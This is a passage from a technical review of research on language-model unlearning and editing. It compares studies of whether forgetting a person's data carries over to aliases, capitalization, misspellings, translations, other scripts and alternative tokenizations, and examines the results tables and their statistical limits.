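| Deliberate imagination | 85.67 | 85.28 | −0.39 |
| Single-name replacement | 72.16 | 86.19 | +14.03 |
| Improved single-name replacement | 85.95 | 89.06 | +3.11 |
| Replacement with 20 names | 84.13 | 88.90 | +4.77 |

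Distilled refusal trains the model to imitate the refusals it gives when a prompt tells it to forget someone. Deliberate imagination lowers the model's score for each word that comes next in the documents, then trains the model on these adjusted predictions. Single-name replacement is Eldan and Russinovich's method. The last row is the team's own method, and the improved form is that method with only one substitute name.

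Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the methods are "robust to the variation of entity names". The table seems to support this, since no method loses more than three points under the alias and the average over all seven rises from 83.0 to 85.7.

### What the original model knew

The table has no row for the original model, although its score under the full name must have been low. The team kept a question only if the model's answer had a ROUGE score above 0.7, so a was below 0.3. Even with a perfect privacy rating, the efficacy would have been below

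2 × 0.3 × 1 / (0.3 + 1) = 0.46,

or 46 on the scale of the table. The real figure was probably much closer to 0, since correct answers also get poor privacy ratings.

That limit doesn't apply to the aliases, because the team selected the questions using only the full name. If the model had never connected "Pepe Batlle" with the president, it would have scored close to 100 under that name even before unlearning.

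The size of this problem depends on how much the original model recalled under the aliases. Suppose the two halves of the score agree, so that an efficacy of 88.90 means the unlearned model answers 11.1 per cent of the questions correctly. The table uses invented values for recall before unlearning to show what this would imply for replacement with 20 names.

| Recall under the alias before (assumed) | Recall after | Ratio |
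|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.1% | 0.12 |
| 60% | 11.1% | 0.19 |
| 20% | 11.1% | 0.56 |
| 11.1% | 11.1% | 1.00 |

Under the full name, recall fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 16 per cent, a ratio of 0.16. The published score is consistent with all four rows. In the first two, forgetting carried over about as well as anyone could hope. In the third, more than half of the recall survived, and in the last, unlearning had no effect.

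After single-name replacement, the model revealed about twice as much under the full name as under the alias. It would be odd if training on the full name had removed more knowledge under the alias than under the full name, so this result suggests that recall under the aliases was already low before unlearning.

If so, the equal scores for NPO are weaker evidence that forgetting carried over than they appear, because all the methods started from the same model and were tested on the same questions. For example, if the original model recalled 60 per cent under the aliases, the 22.4 per cent that remained after NPO would be 0.37 of the original recall, compared with 0.23 for the full name. Forgetting would then have carried over only in part, despite the equal scores.

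The sample is also very small. At the benchmark's average of 4.8 questions per person, nine people have about 43 questions, so a single answer can move the score by more than two points. If these were 43 independent questions with right or wrong answers, a score of 85 would have a standard error of about

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 43) = 5.4 points.

The actual scores are graded, which reduces the error, but questions about the same person are not independent, which increases it. Only the 14-point difference for single-name replacement is clearly larger than this error.

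Liu and colleagues report that some of the aliases also appear, though not often, in the documents used for unlearning. For those people, the alias was part of the training, so the test doesn't measure carry-over to a new name. The overlap could matter most for the team's own method, which uses a program to find all mentions of the person in a document. If that program recognised a nickname as a mention, the training would have treated it like the full name.

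A model can also score high because it has become bad at answering. After gradient ascent, the model produced gibberish, with an average quality rating of 0.01 out of 1. Gibberish reveals nothing under any name, so the alias score of 89.72 is little evidence of what the model associates with the alias. After distilled refusal, the model refused many unrelated questions. After replacement with 20 names, it typically replied that it could find no information on the person and that the name might be misspelled. It might reply this way to any rare name, and the alias test did not check this because it included no aliases of people the model should remember.

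### Charles Philip Arthur George

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, found almost the opposite. They tested 13 existing unlearning methods and a new one, PERMU, on questions that replaced the usual name with another. For example, "Who is the son of Prince Charles?" became "Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George?" The questions come from ZsRE, a collection of short factual questions popular in model-editing research. Of the 293 questions of this type, 73 were for the model to forget and 220 were for it to keep.

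Wang and colleagues trained Phi, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the dataset so that it could answer the questions, and then applied each unlearning method. The table gives the results for the 73 questions with replaced names. Lower values mean better forgetting, except in the last column, which measures how well the model kept other knowledge.

| Method | ROUGE | Probability of the answer | Other knowledge |
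|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 64.84 | 48.81 | 57.06 |
| Task vectors | 85.87 | 79.56 | 67.29 |
| PERMU | 86.53 | 75.29 | 67.13 |
| "Who's Harry Potter" | 91.44 | 83.58 | 68.91 |
| NPO | 92.12 | 82.67 | 68.02 |
| Gradient ascent | 92.35 | 83.25 | 68.10 |
| Direct preference optimization | 96.46 | 84.94 | 68.75 |
| Logit difference | 96.69 | 81.04 | 64.84 |

The other six methods combine gradient ascent, NPO or direct preference optimization with a penalty that protects other knowledge. The penalty changed the ROUGE score by less than one point.

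Several of these methods work by subtraction. For task vectors, engineers train a copy of the model to overfit the unwanted questions, then subtract the resulting change from the weights. In this study, "Who's Harry Potter" subtracts the predictions of such a copy and doesn't replace any names, so its result can't be compared with single-name replacement in the alias test. The logit-difference method subtracts the output of an assistant model that remembers only what the main model should forget. Direct preference optimization instead trains the model to prefer an answer like "I do not know" to the correct one.

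PERMU adds random noise to the tokens that affect the model most, which are usually those of the subject's name. It then trains the model to match its predictions under that noise, minus a fraction of its normal predictions. Wang and colleagues designed PERMU to make forgetting more general, but its ROUGE score on the replaced names was still 86.53.

The best result came from a prompt telling the model to behave as if it knew nothing about the subject. This changes no weights, so it isn't unlearning in the sense used here. It also did the most damage to the model's answers about other things, which may explain part of its lower ROUGE score.

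The high scores for "Charles Philip Arthur George" in the table don't necessarily mean that forgetting failed to carry over from "Prince Charles", because Wang and colleagues don't report how well the models had forgotten the same facts under the usual name. For example, Phi's score of 92 for the full name would not show such a failure if Phi also scored 92 for "Prince Charles". In their experiment on Harry Potter questions, Llama 2-7B still had a ROUGE score of 93.5 after gradient ascent on the exact questions it had been trained to forget, and 93.1 on reworded versions. Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rates so that all methods kept a similar amount of other knowledge, which may have limited how much the models could forget.

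It is also unclear how Phi learned the answers under the second name. The study describes the first stage only as training on the dataset, which may have included the questions with replaced names. If it did, Phi may have memorised a separate copy of each answer under each name, and unlearning may have changed only one. If it didn't, Phi connected the two names remarkably well for such a small model. Even Pythia 12B, about nine times as large, often failed when a Wikipedia redirect replaced the article's title. Separate copies therefore seem more likely, though the two models were trained differently and asked different questions.

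Wang and colleagues provide a reference model, trained only on the questions to keep. Its ROUGE score was 50.43 and its probability 17.04, which would leave a wide gap between it and the unlearned models. However, all five figures in that row exactly match those in the row for reversed questions such as "Who is the father of Prince William?" The two sets contain different questions, so identical results are very unlikely. One set's reference figures may be a copying error, or the team may have used the same reference for both.

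The two studies therefore conflict less than their tables suggest. Liu and colleagues found low recall under the aliases, but they don't show whether it was higher before unlearning. Wang and colleagues found high recall under the replaced names without showing whether unlearning had worked under the usual ones. Another difference is that Llama 2 had learned about Batlle from ordinary text during its main training, while Phi learned its facts from brief training on questions and answers, which may tie a fact more closely to particular words.

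### Synonyms and pseudonyms

A third possible source is the benchmark *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which covers 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia. It includes 6,984 questions meant to draw out knowledge that a model appears to have forgotten. One of the nine question types replaces important terms with synonyms, "such as aliases for people and abbreviations for places".

Synonym questions don't have to contain another name for the person, so their results can't be treated as results for aliases. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and its instructions allowed it to replace terms for the person or for anything else in the question. In the example about the novelist Stephen King, "nom de plume" replaces "pseudonym" and a description of King replaces his name.

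After unlearning, the nine question types together drew more out of Llama 3 8B than plain questions did. Their average ROUGE score was 46.7 after gradient ascent, compared with 31.6 for plain questions, and 24.8 compared with 21.0 after NPO. Before unlearning, the scores were similar, at 77.7 and 76.4. Jin and colleagues name four types as effective, including multiple-choice questions and questions that give a fact and ask for the person. Synonyms are not among the four, which weakly suggests that replacing terms brings back relatively little, but this applies to all kinds of terms, not specifically to names.

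RWKU has a clear advantage over the test with nine people because Jin and colleagues kept only the finished questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly before unlearning. Any synonym question that uses a real alias would therefore have passed this check with the alias in it. The data are public, so someone could pick out these questions and compare each with a version that uses the usual name.

Pseudonyms add a complication because the alias can itself be one of the facts that the model should forget. Stephen King published some books as Richard Bachman, and several RWKU questions have "Richard Bachman" as the answer. Successful unlearning might remove the model's knowledge that King is Bachman but leave facts it learned under "Bachman". The model would then fail a question about King's pseudonym but might still answer one about Bachman's novels, so a test of pseudonyms needs both kinds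 of question.

In another experiment, Jin and colleagues trained only four neighbouring layers of Llama 3 at a time and found that changing the earliest layers gave the best forgetting without harming related knowledge. They suggest that training may distort the meaning of keywords connected with the person, or that the early layers may store more of the facts. The first explanation fits the token account, in which an alias might escape the forgetting, while the second fits the representation account, in which forgetting should reach any alias that leads to the same facts.

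More recent work has not separated aliases from other clues. Mahmood and colleagues removed the usual names from some of their questions in what they call a name-agnostic audit. The audit uses aliases, descriptions, hints and masked names, so a score for the whole set can't show how much a model recalls from an alias alone.

### Aliases after an edit

The largest body of evidence comes from model editing. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that measures how an edit affects related facts. One of its six tests is subject aliasing. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should also name that sibling when asked about "Prince Roger Nelson". The aliases come from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia.

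Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, on models with up to 20 billion parameters. They also tried stating the new fact in the prompt. Accuracy on subject aliasing was at least 86.8 per cent in every setting, much higher than on most other tests. In GPT-2, for instance, ROME averaged 37.6 per cent on questions about other facts about the subject, which the edit should not have changed.

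Cohen and colleagues counted an edit only if the model gave the new answer under the usual name. They also left out test questions that the model couldn't answer correctly before the edit, a check that the alias test for unlearning didn't include. Failed edits and low initial recall therefore can't explain this result, though they might explain the results of the two unlearning studies. This filtering may also partly explain why the accuracy is higher than the 61 per cent that Yan and colleagues found for reworded names after ROME edits.

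The same filter limits whom the result applies to. With Llama 7B, 87 per cent of all test questions about popular subjects passed it, compared with 49 per cent for randomly chosen subjects. The accuracy on aliases therefore comes disproportionately from well-known subjects, which include places and organisations as well as people. Few questions would pass for a private person whose nickname the model barely knows.

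Editing also differs from unlearning in that it adds an answer rather than removing one, so an edit succeeds when the new answer appears. An edit that made the model name the new sibling for everybody would get a perfect score on the aliasing test. RippleEdits doesn't check whether the same fact changed for other subjects, because older benchmarks already do. Meng and colleagues saw this kind of damage when they fine-tuned GPT-J. High accuracy on aliases may therefore come partly from edits that also change the answer for other people.

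*SUIT* tested 100 edits to popular subjects and reports subject-aliasing scores of 100 per cent for AlphaEdit and for the SUIT method itself, but only 13.1 per cent for MEMIT. In the same experiment, MEMIT kept only 7.4 per cent of the other correct answers to the edited questions, such as a person's existing siblings, while the two newer methods kept all of them. This suggests that MEMIT damaged the model more broadly and that its low aliasing score isn't specific to aliases.

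*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran the benchmark on 100 edits, but its scores include only the edits that passed the initial check, between 18 and 99 depending on the model and method. The scores therefore cover different sets of subjects, which makes them harder to compare, and a method that succeeds only on the easiest subjects may look better than it is.

If the high scores are reliable, they support the representation account for locate-then-edit methods, because the edit apparently also applies when a prompt uses an alias. Unlearning methods that train many layers on whole documents may behave differently.

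In these studies, forgetting may also carry over because the names share tokens. "Pepe Batlle" shares a surname with the former president's full name, "Charles Philip Arthur George" includes "Charles", and "Prince Roger Nelson" includes "Prince". A change that depended on the shared word could affect both names even if the model had no common representation of the person. Shared words could not explain forgetting that carried over to an alias like "Jack Back" for David Guetta, but none of these studies reports separate results for aliases with no shared word.

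## Does forgetting carry over to misspellings, lower-case letters and other scripts?

Misspellings, missing capitals and transliterations keep more of a name than most nicknames do, and ordinary models can often still recognise the person. Forgetting might carry over to these variants too, but the evidence is patchy. One experiment compared capitals with lower case, but it tested an event, not a person. Several others changed the language or script of the question, mostly when asking about invented people. Nobody seems to have published a test of misspelled names.

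### "Challenger" with and without the capital

After making Llama 3.2 3B forget the Challenger disaster, Peleg and colleagues tested whether capitalization matters. They took ten of their harmless questions that use "Challenger" in another sense, such as which American carmaker produces a muscle car of that name, and asked each one with both "Challenger" and "challenger". Ideally, the model would have given the same answers as before unlearning, including any mistakes.

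After unlearning with RMU, the method that redirects hidden vectors, the model answered all ten questions with gibberish when "Challenger" was capitalized. In lower case, its answers sounded plausible but were often wrong. It answered the capitalized question about the muscle car with a jumble of phrases like "in the year", but correctly answered "Dodge" in lower case. Peleg and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to filter the exact token rather than its meaning. The training data probably encouraged this, because "Challenger" appeared in the questions to forget but never in those to keep.

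The other five methods gave mixed results:

- **GradDiff**, which combines gradient ascent with normal training on text to keep, led to repetitive or incoherent answers in both forms.
- **JensUn** trains the model to reply "No idea" to forgotten questions. The word "No" intruded into six of the ten answers with the capital and two of the ten without it.
- **NPO** rarely led to gibberish, but in two cases the model brought up the disaster although the question didn't concern it.
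- **PDU**, which treats unlearning as an optimization problem with constraints, and **JensUn++**, a successor to JensUn, left the model fluent in both forms.

Fluent answers alone don't prove that the forgetting was precise. When Peleg and colleagues combined all question types, the model still revealed 92 per cent of the facts about the disaster after PDU, compared with 4 per cent after JensUn++. PDU may therefore have spared the word "Challenger" because it changed little.

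Another possible explanation for the RMU result is that a capital separates the name "Challenger" from the ordinary noun in English, so the two forms may lead to different representations even in a model that has not undergone unlearning. The original model did sometimes react to the capital. When asked which ship the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench, was named after, it correctly answered "HMS Challenger" with the capital but wrongly answered "Trieste" without it. However, RMU damaged answers about a car, a trench and a space shuttle, which have little in common except the word. This fits the token account better than a change to the representation of the shuttle.

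The ten questions measure over-forgetting. They do not measure carry-over, because Peleg and colleagues did not ask about the accident itself in lower case. If RMU's filter responds only to the capitalized token, the model should still reveal facts about the "challenger disaster". Likewise, RMU trained on "Jorge Delgado" might not affect answers about "jorge delgado". The surname has the same ambiguity, since "delgado" is Spanish for "thin".

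### Varchi and Montevarchi

Forgetting can also spread to a name that merely looks similar. Liu and colleagues give sample answers from Llama 2 after it unlearned Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist and historian. One question is which industries helped Montevarchi, a town in Tuscany, grow under the Medici. The correct answer is agricultural trade, wool and silk.

After gradient ascent, the model repeated the meaningless word "Vargese". After NPO, it wrote about Montepulciano, a different Tuscan town. After deliberate imagination, it also wrote about Montepulciano, "now known as Montevarchio". The model did better after the methods that replace names, keeping to the right town and naming textiles or, in one case, wine.

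The three methods that failed all lower the probability of the words that come next in the training document, including the pieces of "Varchi", so the model may have recognised the town but avoided writing its name. Its answers about Varchi himself fit this explanation, since after deliberate imagination it called him "Varcì" and "Varcìo".

However, the shared letters may not be the cause. Montevarchi probably appears on Varchi's Wikipedia page, which was the training text, so these methods may have suppressed the town's name directly. A better test would use a similar name from outside the document, such as Cabo Delgado for Jorge Delgado. These are also single answers that Liu and colleagues chose as illustrations, so they show that the error occurs but not how often.

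### What to expect from misspellings

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing misspellings. One of its 25 types of paraphrase uses an alternative spelling of any word in the question, not necessarily the name, and an accepted alternative spelling is not an error. Of the 25 types, changing a modal verb left the forgotten answers most accessible in all three model families.

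Without a direct test, we can only combine the results on case and tokenization with what ordinary models do with typos. A filter tied to one token would miss nearly every misspelling. In the toy tokenizer, there are seven ways to drop one letter from "Delgado", and all of them destroy the token Delgado:

| Letter dropped | Tokens |
|---|---|
| D | el, gado |
| e | D, l, gado |
| l | D, e, gado |
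| g | Del, ado |
| a | Del, g, d, o |
| d | Del, g, a, o |
| o | Del, g, ad |

Locate-then-edit methods don't depend on a single token in this way, but they may still miss many misspellings. In the MEMIT test by Baser and colleagues, 62 per cent of the recall remained under alternative tokenizations, which left the spelling unchanged. A typo changes the letters as well as the tokens, which probably moves the entity representation further from the one the engineers edited.

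On the other hand, the model has less to reveal when a name is misspelled, because it often fails to recognise the name even before unlearning. Suppose it could answer 60 of 100 questions with the name misspelled before unlearning. If 62 per cent of those answers survived, as in the tokenization test, it would still answer about 37. This is a guess, and the true number could be anywhere from almost none to 60.

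Methods that damage the model more widely would hide more. GradDiff spoiled the answers to both "Challenger" and "challenger", so it might also block questions with a typo, but it would spoil answers to harmless questions too. After replacement with 20 names, a typical refusal is that the name might be misspelled, which could prompt users to try other spellings.

### Translating the question

The question "Где родился Jorge Delgado?" is in Russian but keeps the name in Latin letters, while "Where was Хорхе Дельгадо born?" is in English with the name in Cyrillic. Only the second uses a variant of the name. Experiments on unlearning usually translate the question, and some also change the script of the name. None of the experiments described here changes only the name.

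Liu and colleagues translated their questions about real people into Spanish and French, in which most names would stay the same. They used models that had unlearned two people at a time. The table uses the efficacy score from their alias test, where 100 means the model reveals nothing.

| Method | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 88.30 | 87.00 | 81.12 |
| NPO | 79.93 | 81.25 | 79.48 |
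| Distilled refusal | 84.15 | 84.57 | 88.42 |
| Deliberate imagination | 83.38 | 77.91 | 82.07 |
| Single-name replacement | 75.89 | 76.37 | 70.36 |
| Improved single-name replacement | 87.07 | 83.71 | 88.06 |
| Replacement with 20 names | 86.42 | 83.91 | 87.01 |

The average falls only slightly, from 83.6 in English to 82.1 in Spanish and 82.4 in French. Forgetting therefore seems to carry over well, but this table, like the one for aliases, has no row for the original model. Llama 2 was trained mostly on English text, so it may have been less accurate about these people in Spanish and French even before unlearning.

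*OFMU* (Asif and Amiri, 2025) avoided part of this comparison problem by asking questions in a second language but requesting answers in English. It tested Llama 2 7B on the TOFU benchmark's fictitious authors. All six methods produced less forgetting on these questions than on English paraphrases. NPO's score fell from 0.41 to 0.33, and RMU's from 0.28 to 0.22. The scale of these scores is hard to interpret, because gradient ascent scored 0.21 on the paraphrases but practically zero in the paper's main test of the same forgetting task. The two tables almost certainly use different measures.

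### Answers in the wrong language

Translated questions can also make a model appear to have forgotten facts that it still gives in its answers. Hwang, Kim and colleagues found this in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), using 40 invented people with seven attributes each, such as birthday, occupation and religion. They wrote questions about every attribute in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean, and trained Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B until both answered almost perfectly. They then made the models unlearn some of the people, using only the English questions.

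Hwang and colleagues kept the names in their English spelling in all five languages because they feared that a model might not recognise translated names as referring to the same person. Their experiment therefore isolates the effect of the language around the name, but it can't show how forgetting carries over to a name in another script.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers about the forgotten people after GradDiff. "Exact" counts only answers that match the expected text, and "judged" counts answers that ChatGPT rated as having the same content.

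| Language of the question | Llama 2, exact | Llama 2, judged | Qwen2, exact | Qwen2, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36 | 43 | 0 | 43 |
| German | 57 | 57 | 0 | 43 |
| Chinese | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Russian | 64 | 64 | 0 | 36 |
| Korean | 64 | 64 | 0 | 64 |

Qwen2 answered nearly all questions in Chinese, whatever language they were in, which made it seem by exact match to have forgotten everything except in Chinese. When Hwang and colleagues asked in English about the education of Melanie Ball, an invented person, the model replied in Chinese, and a comparison with the English text counted this as forgetting. The same comparison made the model appear to have lost its knowledge of the people it should remember, although ChatGPT judged at least 90 per cent of its answers about them correct.

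Hwang and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent lowers the probability of the English words in the answer, so a multilingual model can still give the same answer in another language. This would also explain why Llama 3.1 8B, another model that knows several languages well, switched to Spanish when asked in English, while Llama 2, which is weak outside English, hardly switched. The switching clearly fits the answer account, because the model still identifies the person and retrieves the fact but avoids certain words.

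The judged scores for Llama 2 show that forgetting carried over partly to the other languages. The model still answered 43 per cent of the questions in English and 57 to 64 per cent in the other languages. The names were spelled the same way throughout, so spelling can't explain the difference.

The sample is tiny, however. All scores on the forgotten people are multiples of one fourteenth, so the test probably covered two people with seven questions each. The difference between 43 and 64 per cent would then be three answers. Some correct answers may also be guesses. With two possible genders, three religions and three levels of education, a model choosing at random would be right about 20 per cent of the time.

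If Liu and colleagues compared Spanish answers with English reference texts, the language mismatch could also have raised their scores, though probably only the half based on shared words.

### The language of the answer matters more

Skow and colleagues ran by far the largest test, with 174 combinations of language and script. They trained three small models on invented authors and other material in one of 27 languages, then made them unlearn part of it in that language. They stopped each run once the model had lost about 95 per cent of the knowledge in the training language, so that all methods could be compared at a similar level of forgetting.

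Their measure includes both the recall before unlearning and a model that never learned the facts:

R = (p(unlearned) − p(never trained)) / (p(before) − p(never trained)).

Each p is the average probability that a model gives to the correct answer. R is 1 if nothing has changed and 0 if the unlearned model behaves like one that never saw the facts. The table shows the share removed, 1 − R, as a percentage, for models trained in one language.

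| Method | Training language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 |
| GradDiff | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 |

Forgetting carried over almost completely on average when only the question was in a new language, but more than a third of the knowledge survived RMU when the answer was in a new language too. This fits the explanation by Hwang and colleagues, since an answer in another language uses different words. The 110.5 per cent for GradDiff means that the model assigned the correct answer a lower probability than a model that had never learned it did, which is a sign of wider damage.

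Forgetting carried over less well to some languages than the averages suggest. In the language where it carried over least, 26 per cent of the knowledge remained after GradDiff, 49 per cent after SimNPO and 75 per cent after RMU. Many of the most resistant languages have little text on the web, but Russian and Chinese were also among them. The figures for questions and answers in another language need some caution, because the models had learned few facts in those languages before unlearning. Training had raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in the training language but by only 0.09 in other languages, and dividing by such a small gain makes the percentages unstable.

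According to *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), forgetting carries over better between languages that are related or share a script. Forgetting trained in English carries over better to Russian than to Chinese. Russian uses a different alphabet from English but belongs to the same language family. Forgetting trained in Turkish can carry over better to English and German than to Chinese. Turkish is unrelated to all three but shares an alphabet with English and German. Forgetting carries over best between languages that share both a family and a script, such as English and German.

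### One language in two scripts

Hindi and Chinese can also be written in Latin letters, so they allow a closer look at script. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese and added romanized versions of the last two. They tested methods including gradient ascent, NPO and their own method, UNLEARN, which looks for the directions in the weights that encode the facts and removes them.

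In experiments with Hindi, forgetting trained in English carried over better to romanized text than to Devanagari. Forgetting trained on romanized Hindi also carried over better to Devanagari than forgetting trained in English did. Chinese and its romanization, pinyin, followed a similar pattern. Forgetting therefore carries over better between texts that share a language or a script, which suggests that the model stores part of each fact in a form that depends on the script.

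*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, a later paper by the same researchers, gives the clearest example. After Llama 3 unlearned the authors in English with UNLEARN, it passed the TOFU test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but failed it in Devanagari. After unlearning in Hindi, it passed in Hindi but not consistently in the other languages.

TOFU uses a statistical test to compare the unlearned model with one trained without the forgotten authors, and a p-value above 0.1 counts as success. Passing this test in another language or script doesn't necessarily show that forgetting carried over. A model that could hardly answer questions in romanized Hindi before unlearning would resemble the reference model from the start, so it might pass without having forgotten anything. Most methods fail the test outside the training language, but they also failed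 it in English, so their results can't show whether forgetting carries over from English. For Llama 3 in English, NPO failed with a p-value of 0.03, while UNLEARN passed with 0.26.

An intervention on the weights gives better evidence that languages share a representation of the facts. UNLEARN can separate the directions that all languages use for the facts from those specific to one language. When Lizzo and Heck removed the shared directions, the model forgot the facts in every language. Removing the directions specific to one language made the model worse mainly in that language. They also found that forgetting carried over better in newer models, such as Llama 4 compared with Llama 3.

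An example from Skow and colleagues comes closest to a test of a transliterated name. The question, in Hindi, is which genre the invented author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. They made the model unlearn the answer using questions in romanized Hindi, where the name is "Kālkidān Aberā", and then asked it in Devanagari, where the name is काल्किदान अबेरा. The expected answer was in Devanagari both times.

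| Script of the question | Probability of the answer before | After | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin (used for unlearning) | 0.538 | below 0.001 | below 0.2% |
| Devanagari | 0.984 | 0.955 | 97% |

The model had forgotten the genre in one script and recalled it almost perfectly in the other. Skow and colleagues also report weak carry-over in the opposite direction, so the higher starting value in Devanagari can't fully explain the difference. The language and the answer were the same in both scripts, so neither translation nor a change in the answer's wording can explain the result. This case counts against the idea that unlearning suppresses the answer itself, since that would have affected both scripts.

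This test still doesn't isolate the name, because every other word of the question changed script too. If unlearning affected romanized Hindi in general, an English question with only the name in another script, such as "Where was Хорхе Дельгадо born?", might give a different result. Results may also differ between invented names and real ones like Gaddafi's, which probably appear in a model's training data in both Latin and Arabic letters.

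## Does forgetting survive a different tokenization of the same spelling?

A typo changes a name's letters and tokens, while an alternative tokenization such as Del|gado changes only the tokens. If the forgetting applied to the name itself, it would cover Del|gado as well as Delgado.

Baser and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to five models with public weights, then gave each model the same prompts split into different tokens. On average, the models still gave the old answer on 38.6 per cent of the alternative tokenizations.

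### Thirty splits of every prompt

The models were Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Tulu 3 and Tulu 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Tulu is a version of Llama with different further training, so the five models come from only two families.

The facts came from six datasets. Four of them, CounterFact, RippleEdits, MQuAKE and Known-1000, come from research on model editing and have about 1,000 facts each. The other two, World Facts and Real Authors, are part of the unlearning benchmark TOFU and have 117 and 100 questions. Baser and colleagues turned the TOFU questions into prompts that suit editing methods, and they kept only facts that a model answered correctly under the canonical tokenization.

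The experiment tested each prompt with 30 randomly drawn alternative tokenizations, using the same 30 before and after the change to the model. The models always produced their most probable output, so randomness in generation couldn't affect the comparison. The recovery rate is the share of these tokenizations on which the changed model gives its old answer.

The table gives each method's average recovery rate over the five models.

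| Method | How it works | All six datasets | Real Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Limits the edit to directions that should leave other facts alone | 34.0% | 40.3% |
| CoME | Removes the outdated fact while inserting the new one | 35.4% | 39.8% |
| PRUNE | Limits how much repeated edits distort a weight matrix | 38.6% | 41.7% |
| MEMIT | Spreads each edit over several layers | 39.2% | 42.1% |
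| RECT | Restrains the relative change in the weights | 41.5% | 44.2% |
| Locate-then-Unlearn | Finds the neurons behind a task and unlearns them selectively | 42.8% | 51.7% |

Across all 180 combinations of model, method and dataset, the rate ranged from 19.7 per cent (AlphaEdit in OLMo 2 on MQuAKE) to 58.9 per cent (Locate-then-Unlearn in Tulu 3.1 on Real Authors).

### Facts about real authors

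Real Authors is the closest of the six datasets to personal data. In *TOFU* (2024), the people to forget are authors that GPT-4 invented. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that Real Authors checks whether a model still knows about actual writers afterwards. Baser and colleagues instead made the facts about actual writers the target of unlearning.

These facts were harder to suppress than most. The average recovery rate across all methods and models was 43.3 per cent, about five points above the overall figure. The table compares AlphaEdit, which had the lowest rate across all datasets, with Locate-then-Unlearn, which had the highest.

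| Model | AlphaEdit | Locate-then-Unlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 42.6% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 40.5% | 56.4% |
| OLMo 2 | 37.2% | 37.5% |
| Tulu 3 | 35.7% | 48.7% |
| Tulu 3.1 | 45.3% | 58.9% |

In the four Llama models, Locate-then-Unlearn let through 13 to 16 points more. The gap was even wider on World Facts (averages of 23.0 and 49.0 per cent) but almost disappeared on CounterFact (40.4 and 41.2 per cent). Baser and colleagues don't explain why the method does so much worse on the TOFU questions.

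In their Llama 3 results, the new answer appeared on 30.0 per cent of the alternative tokenizations after AlphaEdit but on only 1.0 per cent after Locate-then-Unlearn, where the new answer is a stock reply such as "unknown". The stock reply therefore hardly extended to other tokenizations, as expected under the token account. However, 41.9 per cent of the tokenizations produced neither the old answer nor the stock reply after unlearning.

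The near-equal rates in OLMo 2 don't necessarily mean that both methods worked equally well. With either method, more than half of the model's answers were neither the old answer nor the new one. Zheng and colleagues tested unedited models and found that a smaller OLMo 2 model lost far more performance from odd tokenizations than Llama 3.1 did. If OLMo 2 could recall only about 40 per cent of these facts from odd tokenizations before editing, both methods left nearly all of that recall in place.

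### Llama 3 before and after an edit

The MEMIT edit described earlier, which left 62 per cent of the recall in place, was for Llama 3 and the Real Authors facts. The table also shows how often the new answer or a different one appeared.

| Answer | Before the edit | After the edit | Of 30 tokenizations, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer | 70.1% | 43.8% | about 13 |
| New answer | – | 29.7% | about 9 |
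| Neither | – | 26.5% | about 8 |

One AlphaEdit edit to the same model, Llama 3, shows all three outcomes. The edit was meant to make the model name George R. R. Martin as the author of *1984*, and with the canonical tokenization it did. With one alternative tokenization the model named George Orwell, and with another it named Michael Moorcock, a different novelist. The last answer doesn't reveal the old fact, but it is wrong, like the edited one.

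Because all six methods were tested on the same tokenizations, the starting value of 70.1 per cent should apply to each of them in Llama 3. The ratio is then 0.61 for AlphaEdit and PRUNE, 0.63 for CoME, 0.66 for RECT and 0.81 for Locate-then-Unlearn. Locate-then-Unlearn, the only one of the six designed purely for unlearning, therefore removed less than a fifth of the recall.

The token account predicts a ratio near 1, and the representation account predicts a ratio near 0. The editing methods have ratios between these two values, which agrees with the rank-one formula.

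A ratio for the canonical tokenization would make this conclusion firmer. Baser and colleagues left out facts on which the edit had failed in a later experiment, but they don't mention doing so when they measured the recovery rates. Suppose MEMIT had failed completely on 10 per cent of the facts. These would still give the old answer on 70.1 per cent of their tokenizations and would account for 7 of the 43.8 points. Among the remaining facts, the recovery rate would be

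(43.8 − 7.0) / 0.9 = 40.9 per cent,

and the ratio would fall from 0.62 to 0.58. Failed edits could matter more for Locate-then-Unlearn, since its stock reply appeared so rarely.

The overall average of 38.6 per cent can't be converted into such a ratio without starting values for the other models and datasets.

The recovery rate also depends on somebody knowing the right answer. A person who doesn't would have to tell apart about 13 old answers, 9 new ones and 8 others. In a separate experiment without access to the original model, Baser and colleagues still identified the old answer as their first choice for 60.9 per cent of facts on average. That experiment included only successful edits, so failed edits can't explain the result.

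### Why hidden vectors predict recall better than tokens do

Even in an unedited model, some tokenizations lead to the right answer and others don't. Baser and colleagues compared two ways of predicting which will. The first, token edit distance, works like the distance between spellings described earlier, but counts tokens instead of letters. The second is the cosine similarity between the intermediate-layer hidden vectors that the two tokenizations produce at the last token of the subject's name.

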